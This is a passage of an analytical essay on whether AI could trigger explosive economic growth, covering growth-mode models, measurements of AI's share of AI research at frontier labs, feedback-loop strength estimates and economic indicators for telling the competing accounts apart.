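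World output gives little warning before growth reaches 5%. If the sector doubles every year, world growth rises only from 3.1% to 3.7% in the first three years, and 3.7% is easily mistaken for growth in an ordinary good year. Someone tracking the sector's own output would notice the change much sooner, but would not know whether it could continue.

Automation would give more warning if it spread gradually through the economy. Cold Takes points out that in most growth models, growth starts to accelerate before machines can do everything, provided automation advances faster than it did in the past. If machines instead became able to replace most workers at almost the same time, growth could jump as quickly as factories could produce the machines.

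Past changes of growth mode suggest a wide range for how long another would take. In Hanson's three-mode fit, farming's weight in world growth rose from 10% to 90% in about 1% of the time output took to double under foraging. Industry's weight made the same rise in about half of farming's doubling time. Applied to today's doubling time of 23 years, these fractions give a range of three months to eleven years. Two cases are too few to show which is more typical, but neither suggests that a change of mode would take several decades.

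Christiano's test for a gradual change is whether world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* reports that Christiano expects this to happen, which would mean four years of growth averaging 19% a year before growth reached 100%. He still gave a fast takeoff about a one in three chance.

Whether growth passes this test depends on how quickly the fastest sector grows. If a small sector doubles every year while the rest of the world economy grows at 3%, total output doubles over four years but never quite doubles within one. If the sector triples every year, the four-year doubling ends only about two months before the first one-year doubling begins. If it quadruples every year, the first one-year doubling begins before the four-year doubling is complete.

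## What present measurements can tell

If an acceleration began in a small sector, world output data might give only a few years' warning. Measuring each link in the AI loop (output to AI labour, AI labour to ideas, and ideas back to output) could give more warning. In late 2026, the evidence is strongest for the first link and weakest for the last.

### From output to AI labour

AI workers run on chips, so the stock of chips limits how many can work at once. World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that total AI computing capacity has doubled every seven months since 2022, or risen about 3.3-fold a year. The estimate counts every AI chip, whether or not it is used for research, and leaves out improvements in software.

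This growth is extremely fast, but it has been roughly exponential. Four years at this pace is about seven doublings, which would have made the growth rate about 2.6 times as high with the AI loop's curvature of 0.20. The steady pace is not evidence against the loop, because people still decide how many chips to buy and do much of the work of making them.

Investors' expectations currently matter more for this link than what AI earns. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, report that AI companies' revenue has grown about threefold a year, with exceptions such as Anthropic, but outside investment pays for most of their spending. In a closed loop, the work of AI systems would earn enough to pay for more of them. If investors lost confidence before that happened, the stock of chips would grow more slowly even if AI kept improving. Local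 opposition can also slow this growth. Developers cancelled at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

Suppose, as a round figure, that AI developers sell $150 billion of services a year. World output is roughly $120 trillion at current prices, so the AI sector's share would be about 0.13%, close to the 0.1% at which the fast-growing sector started in the earlier examples. If AI sales tripled every year while everything else grew by 3%, world growth would pass 5% after about two years and 30% after about four and a half.

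Those dates are almost certainly too early. By the second date, the sector would have to make up a seventh of the world economy. Developers also tend to quote an unaudited run rate, which is a recent month's revenue multiplied by twelve. Their revenue overstates their contribution to GWP, which counts only value added (sales minus purchases from other firms), because they buy a great deal of computing. A wider definition of the sector that included chips and data centres would give a larger share, but much of that income comes from investors rather than from people who use AI.

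The loop also needs machines that can make more machines with little human work. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* includes a measure of this for electronics. Its researchers trace each dollar spent on electronics back through the supply chain to find how much goes to the owners of capital instead of to workers. At 100%, the industry could reproduce itself without human labour. In July 2026 the share was flat or falling slightly. Even a rise would not necessarily show automation, because high profits can also raise the share.

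### From AI labour to ideas

The most detailed figures on automated research come from the companies that do the research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced an index of how much of the company's AI research its own system, Claude, carries out. The index runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy, as Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains. Claude "leads" a piece of work if it can complete most of it from a general instruction while a person supervises. It led 26% of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February, and led or collaborated on more than 90%. It did none of the work fully autonomously.

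Anthropic built the index from internal records, including Slack messages. There is no standard way to make such measurements, and Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledged the risk of using AI to evaluate work that AI produced. The share of work that AI leads is also a poor measure of how much AI speeds up research. If the 26% took no time and people did the rest at their old pace, research would be only about 1.35 times as fast. Any larger gain would have to come from tasks that people and Claude do together.

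OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August the company's research staff used 3.1 eight-hour days of AI agents' time for every day of human work. Before June, agents had worked fewer hours than people. The figure measures working time, so a day an agent spends on a mistake counts as much as a day it spends solving the problem. Over half of the agents' successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention, and high-level planning made up a minimal share of what agents wrote.

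Spending on agents rose even faster. By mid-August the median OpenAI researcher used more than $600 of AI a day, at the prices outside customers pay, up from about $150 in June. Willison (2026), who drew attention to the chart showing this rise, guessed that staff had gained access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. If so, part of the rise may reflect a more expensive model rather than more work.

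Counts of computer code suggest that AI has a large effect on research, but only under strong assumptions. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's contributors merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. From this figure, Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculated that coding agents alone must have more than doubled what a researcher achieves. He assumed that the new code was as good and as concise as the old, and some of his colleagues disagreed with his conclusion. Coding is also only one step in research. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, checking code became the bottleneck at Anthropic once Claude was writing so much of it.

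Computing power is another likely bottleneck. In August, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model for security reasons, and the number of chips assigned to Astra-class training in the workloads it analysed fell by 59% in a week. Researchers moved other work onto the freed chips, which offset about 85% of the fall. They evidently had more experiments waiting than chips to run them on. In that situation, additional AI researchers would partly compete with each other for the same chips.

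METR tested more directly whether AI agents can make discoveries, using a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. The Decoder reports that contestants had made training 33 times as fast in 82 steps, and that each 1% gain had taken roughly 16 hours of human work, worth about $2,500. METR gave six AI models the code from a record set in March 2026 and up to $10,000 each, enough to pay for a gain of about 4% if people did the work. The models made only small contributions. However, the estimate of the human cost is very uncertain, and people had already optimised the code thoroughly, so the results may not apply to fields where easier discoveries remain.

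According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic said in its August 2026 risk report that AI had made its research significantly faster, but it did not yet believe the research was twice as fast as it would have been without AI. METR's later estimate of a doubled pace compares Anthropic with its own past, so it can also reflect more staff and chips. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

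METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Much of it had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it.

### Is the feedback strong enough?

Faster research does not by itself mean that AI progress will keep accelerating. Cunningham and his co-authors, nine economists in all, calculated how much faster it would have to become. They defined a self-sustaining acceleration as one that continues even if the number of human researchers and the amount of computing power stay the same. In their model this happens if three numbers multiply to more than 1:

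return to research × research gain per capability point × capability points per unit of efficiency > 1

Efficiency here means how little computing power it takes to train a model of a given ability. The paper assumes that efficiency and research inputs both triple every year, which makes the return to research 1. It measures capability with an index from Epoch AI, which combines many tests into one score. The score rises by about 6.5 points each time efficiency grows by a factor of 2.7. The feedback therefore sustains itself if one additional point makes research at least 15% more productive.

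They then roughly estimated the actual gain. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when AI gave engineers little or no measurable help. Anthropic staff later reported that a newer Claude model made them four times as productive. Spread over 16 points, this is a gain of 9% a point, compounded. To reach the threshold, their productivity would have had to rise more than ninefold over the same 16 points.

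The fourfold figure is probably too high, as the authors acknowledge, because people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them. In a METR survey, technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. But efficiency may be improving faster than the authors assumed. They used an estimate for the main stage of training, and a newer estimate for the whole process is a tenfold improvement every year. The table applies their formula to these figures, with research inputs still tripling each year. A strength above 1 means the acceleration sustains itself.

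| Productivity gain over 16 points | Gain per point | Loop strength, efficiency triples each year | Loop strength, efficiency rises tenfold each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4-fold | 2.1% | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| 2-fold | 4.4% | 0.28 | 0.59 |
| 4-fold | 9.1% | 0.56 | 1.18 |

The most optimistic combination is already above the threshold. The return to research matters as much as the productivity gain, and economists disagree widely about it. If λ is 1, a return of 1 corresponds to a φ of 0. Davidson's φ of 0.85 for machine learning software would give a return of 6.7, and a gain of 2.3% a point would then be enough to reach the threshold. The return could also be lower than 1. OpenAI reported in July that coding agents' share of its research computing had grown 100-fold in six months, so research inputs may now be growing much faster than threefold a year.

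An average over 16 points also hides recent change. If productivity doubled over the first eleven points and doubled again over the last five, the recent gain would be almost 15% a point. The authors expect the gain to be rising, and they concluded that the feedback is not yet strong enough but could be in the near future. In a July note on the paper for METR (2026), two of them called the calibration "very loose" and said they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

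Even an acceleration that sustains itself today could end. If AI improves only some steps of training, the others become bottlenecks. Some improvements also have a limit. If a program already uses chips at 50% of their maximum efficiency, better code can at most double its speed.

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) uses a measure similar to the reproduction number of a disease, the ratio of the strength of the feedback to how quickly further progress becomes harder. If the ratio is above 1, each improvement leads to larger ones in later generations of AI. The ratio can pass 1 before anyone notices an acceleration, and progress can be very fast while the ratio is below 1, for example because companies are buying more chips. The speed of recent progress is therefore weak evidence of a self-sustaining loop.

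### From ideas to output

AI could improve AI research without improving much else. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow abilities, such as optimising code, from the broad abilities that most of the economy needs. Computers can check whether a program runs faster, so AI gets clear feedback on such work. It is harder to check whether a sales strategy or a hospital's new routine was a good idea. Narrow abilities could therefore improve ever faster while economic growth hardly changed.

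Large gains in coding can lead to much smaller gains in finished software. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180%, but software releases by only 30%. If both figures describe the same developers, doubling coding activity leads to about 19% more releases. Someone still has to decide what to build, test it and persuade people to use it. Some of the extra code may also go into improving existing products, which a count of releases would miss.

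In a 2026 survey of more than 5,000 executives, which Cunningham and colleagues cite, nine in ten reported that AI had not changed their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, the executives surveyed expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years, or less than half a percentage point a year. Capable AI agents did not exist for most of the past three years, so the survey is better evidence about AI's past effects than about what agents will do. Output statistics can also miss benefits. Experiments in which people named a price for giving up chatbots suggest that users gain substantially more than AI companies earn.

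In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, Nordhaus (2015) tested whether progress in computing was about to make economic growth rise sharply. Five of his seven tests were negative. Productivity growth, for example, should have been rising but was slowing. The other two tests pointed to a sharp rise around 2100 if their trends continued. His tests are still a useful list of what to watch, but his data end in 2014 and cannot show how quickly AI would later improve.

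The Stanford Digital Economy Lab now updates a similar set of twelve indicators every month. For each one, its researchers fit a trend to data up to 2019 and simulate how the indicator might have moved afterwards by chance. A value in the top 5% of the simulations counts as strong evidence of a transformation, and one in the next 15% as mild evidence. In July 2026, six indicators were neutral, four gave mild evidence and two gave strong evidence. The indicators for growth in output, output per worker and total factor productivity (output that the amount of labour and capital does not explain) were all neutral.

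The two strong results, capital's share of income and the share of software and research in business assets, are weaker than they sound because both had been rising for years. The researchers compare each indicator with its 2010 level so that a long-lasting trend counts as evidence. Both indicators could therefore score highly without having changed since modern AI arrived. One of the mild results is that electricity generation has recently grown slightly faster than its historical average, which data centres may partly explain.

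### Telling the accounts apart

The next table shows what each account predicts for these measurements if AI becomes able to do most work. The middle column uses the series version of the new-regime account. The single-step version predicts the same as continued steady growth until another step begins.

| Measurement | Restored loop | New growth mode | Continued steady growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing capacity | grows at an increasing rate | settles at a fast, constant rate | slows when investors stop adding money |
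| Source of funding | AI earnings replace outside capital | AI earnings replace outside capital | earnings fall short of investors' hopes |
| AI research | speeds up as the number of AI researchers grows | may become faster, then keeps a steady pace | tasks that need people or chips absorb the gains |
| Software releases and other final products | rise ever faster | rise to a higher growth rate | rise far less than coding does |
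| Productivity growth | keeps rising | rises, then levels off | stays near its recent level |
| Capital's share of income | approaches 100% | approaches 100% | stays well below 100% |

The present figures fit all three columns. Computing is growing fast but steadily, investors still pay for most of that growth, and productivity growth has not changed. Several of these measurements could soon count against continued steady growth, particularly if AI earnings began to pay for new chips. Fewer could distinguish a restored loop from a new growth mode, because growth would rise for some years under both.

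The clearest difference is whether growth keeps rising as AI labour increases or settles at a constant rate. World output is a poor place to look for it at first. In the earlier example of a small automated sector growing by a steady 50% a year, no feedback loop raises any growth rate, yet someone who estimated the curvature B from world output would get these results:

| Years since the start | World growth | Apparent curvature (B) |
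|---|---|---|
| 10 to 20 | rises from 4.9% to 33% | 1.5 |
| 20 to 25 | rises from 33% to 46% | 0.20 |
| 25 to 30 | rises from 46% to 49% | 0.03 |

For a few years the apparent curvature equals that of a fully automated economy with a real feedback loop. The estimate falls to nearly zero only when the sector makes up almost the whole economy. Measuring the sector itself avoids this problem. With a curvature of 0.20, its growth would rise from 50% to about 76% over three doublings, while in a new growth mode it would stay at 50%. Three doublings would take at most five years, but the test works only if outside money no longer determines how fast the sector grows.

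One could also compare the measured curvature with Roodman's historical estimate of 0.55. A match would support the view that AI had restored the old loop. It would also be somewhat coincidental, because the models of an automated economy give 0.20 or less at the current estimate of research returns. A value near 0.20 would confirm that growth rises with AI labour, but not that it follows the old curve. A value near zero, measured within the sector over several doublings, would favour a new growth mode.

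Evidence on AI research could arrive before either of these. In Hanson's model of a new mode, computers become cheaper at a fixed rate however many AI workers there are. In a restored loop, more AI researchers would make the cost of AI work fall faster and faster. Published estimates of yearly efficiency gains rose from threefold in 2024 to tenfold in 2026, but this apparent acceleration may come entirely from what each study counted. The 2024 estimate covers only the main stage of training, while the 2026 estimate covers the whole process.

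A slowdown in the supply of chips would be particularly informative about what drives AI progress. If progress kept accelerating, growing numbers of chips could not be the cause, and a feedback loop would be the most likely explanation. If progress slowed along with the chip supply, most of the recent gains probably came from investment. Cunningham and colleagues ask AI companies to publish figures that could help separate these causes without waiting for a slowdown: how fast their training efficiency improves, how they divide research spending between people and computing, and what share of technical advances AI produces.
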